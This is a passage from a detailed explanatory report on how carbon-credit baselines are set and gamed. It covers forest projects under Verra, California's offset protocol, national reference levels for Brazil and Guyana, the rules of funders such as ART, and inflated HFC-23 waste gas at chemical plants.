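Adverse selection is also still possible, because the maps often leave out land use and ownership. Calyx Global gives the example of a well-protected state reserve at the edge of a deforestation frontier. The map gives it the same risk as other forest there, so its baseline is too high and its managers have more reason to join than the owners of land under real threat.

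Calyx Global compared the new maps with the old baselines of 15 established Brazilian projects and estimated that the projects could receive about 40 percent fewer credits on average. Almost half could lose 50 percent or more, and some at least 90 percent, while a few might gain. BeZero Carbon, another ratings firm, also expects substantial reductions that bring many baselines closer to its own estimates. But the projects that Swinfield and colleagues studied had certified, on average, about four times what they saved. A project with that ratio would need to lose 75 percent of its credits. The 15 Brazilian projects may have been less inflated, but if they were typical, the new maps remove only part of the excess.

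These figures are projections, as Verra had not issued any credits under VM0048 by mid-April 2026. All 97 existing projects of this type must adopt it at their next verification once the final maps for their jurisdiction have been available for six months. A developer who requests verification before that deadline can use the old baseline one more time. Only three of five Peruvian projects seeking verification in April were going to use the new maps, and probably none of four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia were. Calyx Global writes that a number of projects moved early enough to avoid the new maps, but that some had been unable to wait for them. The timing therefore doesn't show how many developers were protecting a generous baseline.

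BeZero Carbon's *Assessment of VCS consolidated REDD methodology* notes that projects to prevent planned deforestation, in which a landowner intends to clear the forest, could not use VM0048 until Verra extended it. Their baselines depend on the landowner's stated plans, which can't be checked against a map of regional risk.

### California's regional averages

California caps the emissions of large polluters and lets them cover part of their emissions with offset credits, most of which come from forests. Owners of managed forests earn these credits by keeping more carbon in their trees than they would under ordinary logging. They therefore earn more credits if the baseline assumes heavy logging that leaves little carbon in the trees.

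California law requires credits to represent reductions that would not otherwise occur. After trouble with earlier programmes in which projects specified their own baselines, the state wrote much of the method into a common protocol. *Carbon Offsets* (Cullenward and Burtraw, 2022), a draft chapter for the official advisory committee on the state's emissions market, describes the protocol's main requirements. The developer must base the baseline on logging that would be legally and economically feasible. The protocol also ties the baseline's average carbon to a regional average called common practice. The regulator, the California Air Resources Board, publishes these regional averages, so a developer can't choose a heavily logged neighbour for comparison.

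However, a developer can still choose which forest to enroll. Suppose half of a region is wet coastal forest with 200 tonnes of carbon per acre, and the other half is dry inland forest with 100. The regional average is 150. A coastal owner with no plans to log can claim credit for the 50 tonnes per acre above the average, while an inland owner would have to add 50 tonnes per acre to reach it. Because the average is accurate for the region but wrong for both owners, the coastal owner joins and the inland owner does not.

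Cullenward and Burtraw report that a 2022 independent audit by Grayson Badgley and colleagues found this pattern in practice. California's averages combined dissimilar species, and the audit found evidence that developers preferentially chose forests whose species naturally hold a lot of carbon. It concluded that about 30 percent of the credits it examined, or roughly 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, did not represent real climate benefits. Cullenward co-wrote the audit, so the chapter doesn't independently confirm this estimate.

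The Air Resources Board disputes the result. According to Cullenward and Burtraw, it objects mainly to the algorithm the audit used to classify forests, and to the audit's use of comparisons for particular species instead of broader averages. A narrow average describes a forest more closely but relies on fewer measured plots. But a broad average also gives developers more opportunity for selection, because it covers forests that differ more from one another. The journal that published the audit invited a commentary from other scientists, who supported the continued use of forest offsets and treated the findings as a reason to improve the science behind them.

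The audit also found that developers constructed baselines that earned the maximum number of credits instead of describing realistic logging. The protocol required only that a logging scenario be possible, not that it be likely, so an owner could meet every requirement with a plan that no forester in the area would follow. One large project in Alaska earned millions of credits for avoiding major harvests, and a few years later the landowner announced that it was ending all logging. The landowner might have stopped anyway, or the income from the credits might have helped it to stop, and the protocol did not require anyone to find out which.

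Washington State limits the damage from a bad baseline without trying to correct it. In California, offsets let companies emit more than the cap, but Washington counts offsets within the cap. If the cap is 100 tonnes, 5 tonnes of offsets leave room for only 95 ordinary permits, so worthless credits waste money but don't raise emissions above the target. Cullenward and Burtraw warn that this doesn't prevent poor credits, and that voluntary markets might lower their standards as a result, since they often compare them with public ones.

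### The case for letting some bad credits through

A registry, the organisation that issues credits, could go back to judging each project separately but inspect the developer's claims more strictly. *Additionality of Carbon Offsets*, a paper in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, compares this option with a standardised baseline, using a game-theory model of a registry and project developers. Developers earn income from the project itself, for example by selling renewable electricity, and from its carbon credits. A project is additional if it cuts emissions below what they would have been without the credit income. The registry can't easily tell whether a project is additional, because only the developer knows how much it earns without credits.

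With a project-specific baseline, the developer reports what it would have emitted anyway. The registry inspects the report and uses that figure if it accepts the project. A standardised baseline is one the registry sets for a whole group of similar projects. The paper finds that project-specific baselines may lead to fewer non-additional credits than standardised ones, but also to a smaller reduction in emissions.

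An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten landowners could each earn 100 credits for protecting their forest. Five would protect it anyway, and five would do so only if paid. Under a standardised baseline, all ten join, and the registry issues 1,000 credits for 500 tonnes of real reductions. Under strict inspection, the registry accepts two of the landowners who need the payment and mistakenly accepts one who doesn't. Unearned credits fall from 500 to 100, but real reductions also fall, from 500 tonnes to 200, because the registry has turned away three landowners who needed the payment.

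The paper cautions environmental groups against simply supporting the method that produces fewer non-additional credits. This makes sense if companies buy credits as a contribution to conservation. But if every buyer uses a credit to justify an extra tonne of its own emissions, strict inspection does better in this example. It raises total emissions by 100 tonnes, while the standardised baseline raises them by 500 (1,000 emitted against 500 saved).

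The paper also finds that a registry may prefer project-specific baselines even when they lead to more non-additional credits, and that its preference typically matches a corporate buyer's. Taking the baseline away from developers therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral choice if the registry chooses the method. This result comes from a theoretical model, so it describes an incentive and isn't evidence about any particular registry.

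### Baselines measured alongside the project

A dynamic baseline deals with California's problem by comparing each project with similar forest instead of a regional average. Verra's VM0045, a methodology for managed forests, uses fixed rules to match the project's plots to plots from national forest inventories at the start. Foresters then measure both groups over time.

Suppose the project plots and the matched plots both begin with 100 tonnes of carbon per acre. Five years later, the project plots hold 112 tonnes and the matched plots 107, so the developer earns credits for 5 tonnes per acre. If a fall in timber prices had led other owners to log less, the matched plots might have held 111 tonnes, and the developer would have earned credits for 1. Under a fixed baseline that assumed logging down to 90 tonnes, the developer would have earned credits for 22 whether or not timber prices fell.

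Zarakas and Badgley (2025) analysed the method for the American non-profit CarbonPlan in *Dynamic baselines close an offsets loophole*, as the American Forest Foundation began auctioning more than a million credits from a programme for family-owned forests. They argue that developers find it harder to claim credit for unrealistic assumptions when the baseline is measured instead of modelled. The rules still have to be sound and enforced, because a poor match can produce a wrong baseline even from accurate measurements.

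Matching also can't account for what the owner intended to do. The foundation let BeZero Carbon, a ratings firm, see the project's boundaries. In what it called a "rudimentary screening", BeZero found an enrolled property with steep ridgetops that loggers were unlikely to touch. At least one other property was already under a conservation easement, a legal agreement that required sustainable forestry. If the plots matched to this land lacked the same terrain or legal protection, the developer would receive credit for trees that nobody was going to cut. These examples show that adverse selection can occur even with a measured baseline, but not how common it is.

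Zarakas and Badgley's main complaint is that the foundation did not publish the locations of the enrolled forests, so outsiders can't test the quality of the matches or see whether logging has moved to nearby land when owners stop. If the displaced logging reaches the matched plots, they lose carbon because of the project, which can inflate the baseline and make the project look more successful.

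### Discounts and quality labels

Regulators who can't find every inflated baseline can lower all of them. Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement established a United Nations market for credits from many kinds of projects, not just forests. Under rules that governments adopted in Glasgow in 2021, a methodology that starts from historical emissions must adjust them downward. The baseline should be below business as usual, so that some real reductions earn no credit and can compensate for errors elsewhere.

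Cutting every baseline by the same percentage works better against small errors than against deliberate inflation. In the earlier example, the forest lost 800 hectares instead of 1,000. A 10 percent cut to the baseline reduces an honest developer's credit from 200 hectares to 100, halving its income. If the developer had inflated the baseline to 2,000, its credit would fall from 1,200 to 1,000, a loss of only one-sixth. The honest developer is therefore more likely to give up. A dishonest developer that can still influence its baseline can also offset the cut by claiming 2,222 hectares, which leaves 2,000. A uniform discount is therefore useful mainly where somebody else has already fixed the method for setting baselines.

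The UN approved the first credits in this market in February 2026, for a programme that distributes efficient cookstoves in Myanmar. The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* reports criticism that the scheme may be "systematically over credited", and that remote audits and weak checks in a conflict zone leave its real emission cuts in doubt. If the critics are right, a lower baseline would not be enough, because it can't correct a false report of how many people use the stoves.

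The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards for carbon credits, allows its Core Carbon Principles label only on credits from methodologies it has approved. Buyers who insist on the label therefore make it harder for developers to choose the most generous methodology. The council approved three methodologies for avoided deforestation in November 2024, including VM0048, according to Calyx Global's *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* (2024).

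The label means that the council accepted the rules, not that it measured the forest. The council approved VM0048 well before Verra had issued any credits under it, so it could not yet know how developers would choose emission factors or report losses. VM0045 is further along than VM0048. Verra (2025) announced the first 18,326 labelled credits under it in December 2025, for the American Forest Foundation's project in Central Appalachia.

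EIA UK (2026), a campaign group that opposes carbon offsetting in principle, argues that voluntary markets remain largely unregulated and open to manipulation despite the label. It cites a study of 95 Verra projects in which about two-thirds of the accredited auditors had missed significant flaws. Developers still supply numbers under an approved methodology, and someone has to check them, so weak auditing would undermine a label as well as an old-style baseline.

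Developers can also keep selling credits without the label, as long as buyers want them. BeZero Carbon reports that credits fetch on average 40 percent more for each step up its rating scale. If that is right, buyers pay for quality, but the firm sells ratings, so it has an interest in the finding. The higher price also has to make up for having fewer credits to sell. A developer with 40 percent fewer credits needs a price about 67 percent higher to earn the same income.

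### Certification after the fact

Swinfield and colleagues consider independent assessment and fewer choices of method critical but not sufficient. An unbiased contractor using a fixed formula can still make a bad forecast, and VM0048 also allows risk models to determine each project's share of the regional total. They recommend that registries issue credits only after comparing the project with similar forests over the same period, as the evaluations of the older projects did. Because no single method is certain, they would ideally consider the results of several, including PACT, which they used in their study.

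Developers would not wait longer for their credits, because under the current rules they already wait until an auditor has verified the loss inside the project, and the comparison forests could be measured at the same time. Swinfield and colleagues note that some methodologies for tree planting and managed forests are already adopting this approach. They suggest it has not yet spread to avoided deforestation because developers could not predict how many credits they would receive, and because of what it would imply about credits that existing projects have already sold.

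The project's investors would bear the uncertainty. Suppose a project costs $600,000 a year and always halves the clearing that would otherwise occur. Each hectare saved earns 400 credits worth $5 each. The investors expect the area to lose 1,000 hectares of forest a year without the project, and a fixed baseline would use the same forecast.

| What happens in the region | Loss without project (hectares) | Loss with project (hectares) | Income with fixed baseline | Income with measured baseline |
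|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing continues as forecast | 1,000 | 500 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Government crackdown | 400 | 200 | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| New road brings settlers | 1,600 | 800 | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |

With a measured baseline, the project earns money for the clearing it prevents. But after a government crackdown there is less clearing to prevent, so investors lose $200,000 a year even though the project has worked as planned. With the fixed baseline they make $1 million, and the registry issues 240,000 credits for reductions the project did not cause.

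Investors can also lose money under the fixed baseline if a new road brings settlers who clear the forest. But they know the baseline before they commit any money, so they can look for forests where clearing is likely to stay below it. This makes projects easier to finance, but it also allows adverse selection. With a measured baseline, the developer has to find investors willing to finance an uncertain number of credits.

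Swinfield and colleagues suggest that buyers spread their money across several projects, which would reduce the effect of errors in any one estimate. They also suggest issuing fewer credits than the estimate supports, as a margin of safety. This would protect the climate claim but reduce the income of projects that already have fewer credits to sell. They accept that prices would have to rise to cover the real cost of protecting forests.

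## National forest reference levels proposed by the countries to be paid

Governments still propose their own forest baselines, although Verra no longer lets project developers set theirs. A developing country that wants payment for reducing deforestation across its territory submits a baseline, called a forest reference level, to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The level is usually given in tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. By mid-2018, 34 countries had submitted one, according to *Results-based payment* (Angelsen, Hermansen and colleagues, 2018). All of them started from historical averages, and many then adjusted the result.

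A national baseline avoids some of the problems of project baselines. A government that submits one for the whole country can't enrol only its safest forests, and clearing that moves from one district to another is still counted. A government can also fairly claim credit for its own crackdown on illegal logging, while a project developer can't fairly claim credit for a government crackdown. But the government still chooses the historical period, the definition of forest and any adjustment to the baseline.

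### What the UN experts check

Countries submit reference levels voluntarily. The rules let them start with poor data and improve their levels step by step. UNFCCC (2011) also invites countries that adjust for "national circumstances" to explain how. Experts then carry out a technical assessment. For Guyana's latest submission, one expert from Ghana and one from the Netherlands did this over five days in March 2025. The government answered their questions and sent a revised version in June, and the UN published the experts' findings in November.

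UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level* (2025) sets out two tasks for the experts. They assess how far the country's information follows the guidelines, and they offer a "facilitative, non-intrusive, technical exchange" to help it improve. Neither task includes refusing a level. If the experts still see a weakness in the revised version, they list it as an area for future improvement, which the country addresses as its capabilities and policies allow. Angelsen and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons for this consensual approach but point out that it makes systematic bias across submissions harder to detect.

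### Predicting emissions and deciding when to pay

A reference level can serve as a prediction of business as usual or as the crediting baseline, the level below which payment starts. *A stepwise framework for developing REDD+ reference levels* (Herold, Angelsen and colleagues, 2012) gives three reasons why the two might differ.

Fairness between countries is one consideration in setting the crediting baseline. Negotiators could set it higher for the poorest countries and lower for middle-income ones, which can afford to make some reductions without payment.

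Another reason to set a reference level below expected emissions is to get more from a limited budget. Suppose a donor has $50 million for a country that would emit 50 million tonnes without payment, and expects it to emit 40 million with payment. If the reference level is 50 million tonnes, the donor can offer $5 for each of the 10 million tonnes below it. Lowering the level to 45 million leaves 5 million tonnes to pay for, so the donor can offer $10 for each. The country expects the same total, but it earns twice as much for each further tonne it saves.

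The remaining reason is uncertainty. If the prediction could easily be too high, a lower crediting baseline reduces the risk of paying for nothing.

This distinction is politically controversial, and Herold and colleagues note that no UNFCCC decision recognises it. Countries therefore do not have to specify whether the level they submit is meant as a forecast or as fair compensation. A government can defend a generous level as either, and evidence against the forecast does not settle whether the compensation is fair.

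### How the choices change the payment

Suppose a country with dense forest and open woodland seeks payment for reducing emissions in one year. Clearing dense forest released an average of 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year over the previous ten years, 40 million a year over the previous five, and 35 million in the payment year. Clearing open woodland released 10 million tonnes in each of the previous ten years and 13 million in the payment year. The price is $5 a tonne, which the Green Climate Fund, the UNFCCC's funding arm, set in 2017 for its first forest payments.

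| The country's choices | Baseline (million tonnes) | Observed (million tonnes) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year average, all wooded land | 50 | 48 | $10 million |
| Five-year average, dense forest only | 40 | 35 | $25 million |
| Ten-year average, dense forest only | 50 | 35 | $75 million |
| The same, raised 10 percent for "national circumstances" | 55 | 35 | $100 million |

The payment varies tenfold although the same trees fell. The narrower definition of forest raises it by excluding the increase in woodland clearing, and the longer period raises it by including years of heavier clearing. The government could give a respectable reason for each choice. Guyana, for example, defines forest as at least one hectare with 30 percent canopy cover and trees that can grow to 5 metres. It uses the same definition in its national greenhouse gas inventory but a different one in its reports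 to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

Angelsen and colleagues call the self-interested selection and use of data "gaming". They distinguish it from fabrication, since a government can game its reference level with accurate figures by letting its interests influence the choices that setting a level requires. They argue that financial and political interests, uncertain numbers and flexible guidelines together make gaming likely.

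Donors also have an interest in large reported reductions. Norway is the largest funder of forest payments to Brazil, and its politicians have repeatedly claimed that the payments reduced deforestation enough to avoid emissions equal to 70 years of Norway's own. Angelsen and colleagues reply that after ten years of funding, nobody had rigorously shown that Norway's money caused the fall in deforestation.

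The direction of countries' adjustments is more suspicious than any single choice. Deforestation in Peru had been rising since the early 2000s, so Peru extrapolated the trend and set a reference level for 2020 that was 20 percent higher than the one for 2015. This allowed it to report a reduction even if deforestation increased somewhat. Peru's forecast was reasonable, but countries where deforestation was falling did not extrapolate their trends downwards. Angelsen and colleagues illustrate this asymmetry with Peru and Brazil. Two countries are too few to show how common it is, or to rule out that each simply preferred a familiar method.

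### Brazil's two averages

Brazil created the Amazon Fund in 2008 to receive payments for reduced deforestation, mostly from Norway and Germany. The fund's baseline is the average deforestation of the previous ten years, updated every five years, so it compared 2006 to 2010 with the average for 1996 to 2005. In its submission to the UN, Brazil also started from 1996 but kept that starting year for later periods. The period averaged therefore grows to 15 years at the first update and 20 at the second, and always includes the years of heavy clearing before the mid-2000s.

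The difference starts small and then grows. In this invented example, a country cleared 20,000 square kilometres a year for ten years before it began to reduce deforestation. All figures are in thousands of square kilometres a year.

| Years | Cleared | Rolling ten-year baseline | Reduction credited | Baseline with fixed start | Reduction credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
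| 16–20 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 8 |

By the last period, the baseline with the fixed start gives four times as much credit for the same clearing. Brazil's Amazon Fund calculated that reductions from 2006 to 2016 justified payments of $21.5 billion. The reference level Brazil submitted to the UN would have justified $36.4 billion. Angelsen and colleagues note that the difference, nearly $15 billion, exceeded all the international REDD+ funding accumulated by then.

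Neither average is clearly the right counterfactual. The average with a fixed start assumes that clearing would otherwise have stayed close to its old rate, which becomes harder to believe as the years pass. The rolling average treats the results of successful policies as normal, even if clearing would return without them. It also gives the government a reason to hold back, because reducing clearing now lowers the baseline for later payments (the ratchet effect). Deforestation in Brazil later rose significantly after a change in politics, so the low rates of the early 2010s were not permanent.

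Angelsen and colleagues report that Brazil saw the payments as a reward for what it had already achieved, while donors saw them as an incentive for future reductions. A baseline that keeps the old years in the average suits Brazil's view better. Brazil disclosed both methods, and Angelsen and colleagues accept that it was entitled to use different levels for different purposes. But by using two levels at once, Brazil gave different audiences different expectations of future deforestation.

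The higher level did not bring in another $15 billion, because donors had never promised to pay the full amount. Brazil had received less than 6 percent of even the Amazon Fund's lower figure, leaving most of its claimed results unpaid. In 2016, while deforestation was rising, the scheduled update drastically lowered the fund's ceiling for donations, and Norway warned that its payments might stop. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, avoided the question of recent performance by continuing to pay for results from 2006, the year with the most.

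### Guyana and the countries that cleared little

A country that has cleared little of its forest can earn almost no credit if its reference level is its historical average rate of loss. Forest covers about 85 percent of Guyana, and from 2009 to 2022 the country lost between 0.02 and 0.079 percent of it a year. A country losing 0.05 percent a year could earn credit for only that 0.05 percent, even if it stopped clearing altogether. A country that cut its annual loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would earn ten times as much per hectare of forest. Supporters of crediting low-deforestation countries argue that historical averages reward past destruction and leave countries like Guyana without money to resist miners, loggers and farmers.

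Guyana's agreement with Norway used a "combined incentives" level, set above the country's own low historical rate. Guyana also submitted a combined level to the UN in 2014. According to the Government of Guyana's *Guyana's Revised Forest Reference Level 2023* (2024), the 2014 level averaged emissions from forest loss across the tropics with Guyana's own rate for 2001 to 2012. For example, if a country loses 0.05 percent of its forest a year and the tropics lose 0.45 percent, the combined level is 0.25 percent. The country could double its clearing to 0.10 percent and still earn credit for the remaining 0.15 percentage points.

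Guyana proposed a reference level of 46.3 million tonnes a year, based partly on deforestation in other countries. The level works better as a crediting baseline than as a prediction, because clearing in Indonesia or Bolivia is weak evidence of how much forest Guyana would have cleared. Guyana's emissions averaged 11.0 million tonnes a year from 2018 to 2022, although the two figures cover somewhat different activities and gases. Critics object that under such a level countries are paid for reductions that did not occur. Angelsen and colleagues add that donors find it hard to explain to taxpayers why they are paying for "reduced emissions" while deforestation increases.

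In December 2024, Guyana proposed a new level of 141.9 million tonnes a year, more than four times what remained after the technical assessment.

| Component (million tonnes a year) | Proposed, December 2024 | Revised, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average emissions, 2018–2022 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Addition of 0.1 percent of the forest's carbon | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Carbon absorbed by standing forest | 106.5 | −68.1, reported separately |
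| Level for emissions | 141.9 | 32.7 |

Most of the original figure came from adding the carbon that Guyana's forests absorb to the country's emissions. The experts pointed out that it should have been subtracted. They also found that Guyana had ignored natural tree deaths when it estimated absorption, and had counted all soil carbon as lost in the year of clearing instead of gradually. Guyana had also underestimated the soil carbon released by mining, an error that worked against it. The government had disclosed all the main components, so the 141.9 million looks more like an accounting mistake than an attempt to hide something.

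The revised level still includes the addition of 0.1 percent, which nearly triples the historical average. Guyana's emissions could therefore rise from 11 million to almost 33 million tonnes before they exceeded the level. Guyana expects more pressure on its forests from a growing population, new infrastructure and rising gold and timber prices. As evidence, it noted that gold prices peaked in 2012, a year with one of its highest deforestation rates. But the rate that year was 0.079 percent of forest area, while the revised level amounts to about 0.15 percent of the forest's carbon each year. The two measures differ because the level also includes damage to forest that remains standing, but a gold boom like that of 2012 would hardly explain the gap. The UNFCCC reports that the experts asked for a fuller justification and commended Guyana for providing it.

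Some independent evidence suggests that such countries will lose forest faster in future. The main reference for both sides is a 2024 study by Teo and colleagues, which covers 310 countries and regions with high forest cover and low deforestation. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which had approved VM0048, cites the study's conclusion that most of them can expect more deforestation between 2020 and 2038 than their history suggests, in *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Jurisdictional REDD+* (2026). In *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard* (2025), comments from the German research institute Öko-Institut, Schneider, Lauer and colleagues instead emphasise the study's finding that deforestation was lower than before in 43 percent of the places studied.

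The study therefore supports an upward adjustment for many of these countries, but not automatically for all of them. If every country gets the same addition, those in the 43 percent can earn credits without protecting any forest and have the most reason to join. The addition may also be too small for a country about to build roads through its forest.

### The funders' rules

The UN process does not pay countries itself, and each funder can apply its own accounting. *From reference levels to results*, a review of countries' reporting, notes that the 11.5 billion tonnes of reductions they have reported to the UN differ from the amount that counts towards payment. The Green Climate Fund, the World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility and the Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) each limit the effect of a generous baseline differently. ART issues carbon credits to governments under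 its TREES standard.

The Green Climate Fund limited the effect of inflated baselines mainly by capping payments. Its first programme, worth $500 million, paid for reductions achieved between 2014 and 2018. It accepted countries that had met the UN's requirements, and no country could request more than $150 million. At $5 a tonne, that cap covers 30 million tonnes. A country already claiming 40 million tonnes could not earn more from the fund by inflating its baseline further or by saving more forest. Countries also kept the reductions to count towards their own climate targets, so the fund was not buying offsets for its own emissions, and an inflated claim would mainly have diverted aid from a better use.

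The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility puts more of the burden of proof on countries that want an upward adjustment. They have to show that circumstances have changed, so that past rates probably underestimate future deforestation. They also have to explain what prevents them from protecting the forest and how their plans would overcome it. Guyana took its 0.1 percent from this fund's methodology. Under guidelines from 2015, the facility could hold back between 10 and 55 percent of the payment as insurance, depending on risks that included statistical uncertainty. In Mozambique's Zambézia province, slash-and-burn farming later reversed all the reductions achieved under a programme the facility supported. The reversal illustrates why a fund might hold back some of the payment, though it does not show that the baseline was inflated.

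ART gives countries less choice over the historical period. Under TREES 2.0, the baseline is the average of the five years immediately before the programme starts, so a government can't include an earlier decade of unusually high emissions. The draft of TREES 3.0 that ART published for consultation in 2025 would also require a new five-year average at each renewal, and would prevent the baseline from rising unless the country adds new activities or stores of carbon to its accounts.

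A government can still influence the result by choosing when to start. The draft allows a start date up to four years before ART accepts the country's initial proposal. Schneider and colleagues object that a country could retroactively claim credit for a fall in deforestation that had some other cause. They also point out that renewal is voluntary, so a country can leave when its emissions are about to exceed its level. The rule against raising the level therefore applies only to countries that still expect to benefit.

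Their more fundamental objection is that the average of one five-year period often predicts the next one poorly. Herold and colleagues had found something similar when they compared provinces within three countries. If one province had 1 percent more past deforestation than another, its expected future deforestation was only 0.57 percent higher in Vietnam, 0.51 percent higher in Brazil and 0.21 percent higher in Indonesia.

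These errors do not cancel out, because ART issues credits for emissions below the baseline but doesn't deduct any for emissions above it. Suppose two states each have a baseline of 100 tonnes, and commodity prices reduce emissions to 80 in one and raise them to 120 in the other. If neither state does anything, the first earns 20 credits and the second none. The baselines were right on average, but none of the 20 credits represents a reduction the state made. If each state instead cuts its emissions by 50 tonnes, to 30 and 70, together they earn 100 credits for 100 tonnes of real reductions. This is why Schneider and colleagues expect over-crediting to be worst where governments make only small or moderate cuts.

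TREES deducts credits for uncertainty, but the deduction mainly covers measurement errors, such as errors in the mapped area of clearing. It leaves out the larger risk that past deforestation is a bad guide to the future. Schneider and colleagues would lower every baseline enough to cover this risk with 95 percent confidence. They were commenting on a draft of the standard and based their criticism on a preliminary analysis. ART has since completed its review of the standard, according to Rainforest Foundation US's *TREES 3.0 Standard Review Outcomes Analysis for Indigenous Peoples and Local Communities*, so some provisions may have changed.

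### Tighter conditions in 2026

ART has a separate crediting level for countries with high forest cover and low deforestation. Under TREES 2.0, this level includes an annual addition of up to 0.05 percent of the carbon in the forest, half the rate that Guyana used in its UN submission. TREES 2.0 does not require evidence of an imminent threat. ART reduces the credits only if emissions rise at least 15 percent above the historical average, so a country could receive the full addition while its emissions were 14 percent above that average. ICVCM considered a persistent increase of this kind unlikely. It accepted the threshold because forest emissions fluctuate naturally and it had no evidence for a better one.

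In April 2026, however, ICVCM refused to label these credits until ART tightened its rules. Its decision, *M49_ART_TREES_v2.0_HFLD_2026* (2026), requires countries to provide local evidence that past emissions significantly underestimate future ones, or that their earlier efforts had already reduced emissions. Auditors must then check whether the likely increase in emissions is comparable to the amount added to the reference level, and repeat the check at every renewal. If auditors apply this strictly, a country with no real threat to its forest can't use the higher level.

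The decision also removes a contradiction. TREES requires countries to set aside some credits as insurance against later forest loss, and countries with a steady history could set aside fewer. Low-deforestation countries were therefore using their stable past to reduce their insurance, while justifying a higher baseline by claiming that the same past was a poor guide to the future. ICVCM told ART to abolish this automatic discount.

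ICVCM added another of the new conditions partly because of the UN assessment of Guyana, which it took as evidence that existing audits were probably not enough to prevent overestimated reductions. Auditors must now compare a country's estimate of the carbon in its forests with other credible sources and publish the result. The UN experts could not refuse Guyana's level, but they had published the errors they found, and ICVCM could act on those findings because it can withhold a label.

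The new conditions came too late to prevent most of the damage, if there was any. By May 2026, ART had issued 58.4 million low-deforestation credits under TREES 2.0, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an American group that supports them (*Integrity Council outlines path forward for CCP eligibility of ART TREES HFLD*, 2026). Even without the label, these credits remain eligible for CORSIA, the international scheme under which airlines offset part of their emissions. Any credits based on a nonexistent threat to forests would therefore let airlines emit carbon without actually offsetting it.

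## Factories and electricity users that raised their own baselines

Satellite images can show that a forest baseline was too high, but not whether this was deliberate. Factories leave better evidence of intent, because meters and production records show what they did each day. Chemical plants that earned carbon credits for destroying a waste gas made less of the gas when it could not earn them credits. Two American paper mills bought extra electricity for five days so that their normal consumption would later look like a saving. These companies changed their behaviour to raise the baseline, rather than choosing a favourable comparison or forecast.

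### Credits for destroying waste gas

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce some HFC-23 as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), industrialised countries could count emission cuts in developing countries towards their own targets. Chemical plants there could earn credits by burning their HFC-23 instead of releasing it. The gas warms the climate so strongly that burning one tonne earned thousands of credits.

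Burning it was also cheap. Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* put the cost at about 22 cents a ton and the income at up to $16, around 70 times as much. Both figures appear to be per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount one credit represents. At the time, 19 of these projects accounted for half of all CDM credits.

A plant's baseline was the HFC-23 it would have released without the credits, normally all the HFC-23 it made. Making more HFC-23 therefore raised the baseline, and burning the extra gas kept the plant's observed emissions close to zero.

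Suppose a plant produces 200 tonnes of HFC-23 a year and earns 10,000 credits for each tonne it burns, or 2 million credits. If the operator runs the process less efficiently and produces 300 tonnes, the plant earns 3 million credits. At $16 a credit, the additional 100 tonnes bring in almost $16 million after the cost of burning them. Burning the extra gas does not benefit the climate, because that gas would not have existed without the credits.

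A plant can also produce more waste by making more HCFC-22, even if few customers want it. HCFC-22 does further damage if it escapes, because it is itself a greenhouse gas 1,810 times as powerful as carbon dioxide, according to Eco-Business.

The CDM guarded against both methods by limiting the HCFC-22 production and the waste rate for which a plant could claim credits. A plant earns no extra credits for waste above a cap, but a plant below the cap can still earn more by increasing its waste to that level. A benchmark set below the plant's normal waste removes that incentive too. The table applies a cap of 250 tonnes and a benchmark of 100 tonnes to the example plant, assuming that it burns all its waste.

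| Rule | Credits with 200 tonnes of waste | Credits with 300 tonnes of waste | Reward for the extra waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.0 million | 3.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Cap of 250 tonnes | 2.0 million | 2.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Benchmark of 100 tonnes | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | none |

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from the registered projects to show that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for it. The same plants could evidently run with less waste, so a technical limit doesn't explain the higher amounts. Schneider proposed an ambitious emission benchmark as the baseline. Plants would still have had good reason to take part, because with the benchmark in the table, burning 200 tonnes would cost $440,000 and earn $16 million.

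The campaign group EIA (2010) pointed to a similar pattern in the main product, HCFC-22. At several plants, production matched the amount eligible for crediting each year, but had been lower or more variable before the plants could earn credits. Demand for refrigerant might explain an increase, but it is unlikely to have matched the limit year after year. EIA was campaigning for tighter rules, and it complained that the World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, defended the existing rules. Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, notes that doubts about the projects went back at least to 2007.

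This evidence shows that plants responded to the credits, but not how many excess credits the scheme issued overall. A strict cap can leave some genuine destruction uncredited, which would offset part of the excess.

### Russian plants that dropped their safeguards

Russian plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and another waste gas, sulfur hexafluoride (SF6), through Joint Implementation, a related Kyoto scheme for projects in countries with their own emission targets. In 2011, three large projects removed the safeguards from their project documents and then increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*.

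In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found this pattern at every Russian project that destroyed either gas under the scheme. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste gas rose sharply between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013 at plants including KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region.

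Waste normally rises with output of a plant's main product, but at two or more of the plants, waste gas rose with no corresponding increase in that product, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015). The article adds that income from credits could exceed the cost of making the main product, so a plant could profit from the waste alone. Schneider disclosed that he sat on the board of the CDM, a parallel scheme, but this has no obvious bearing on the plants' production figures.

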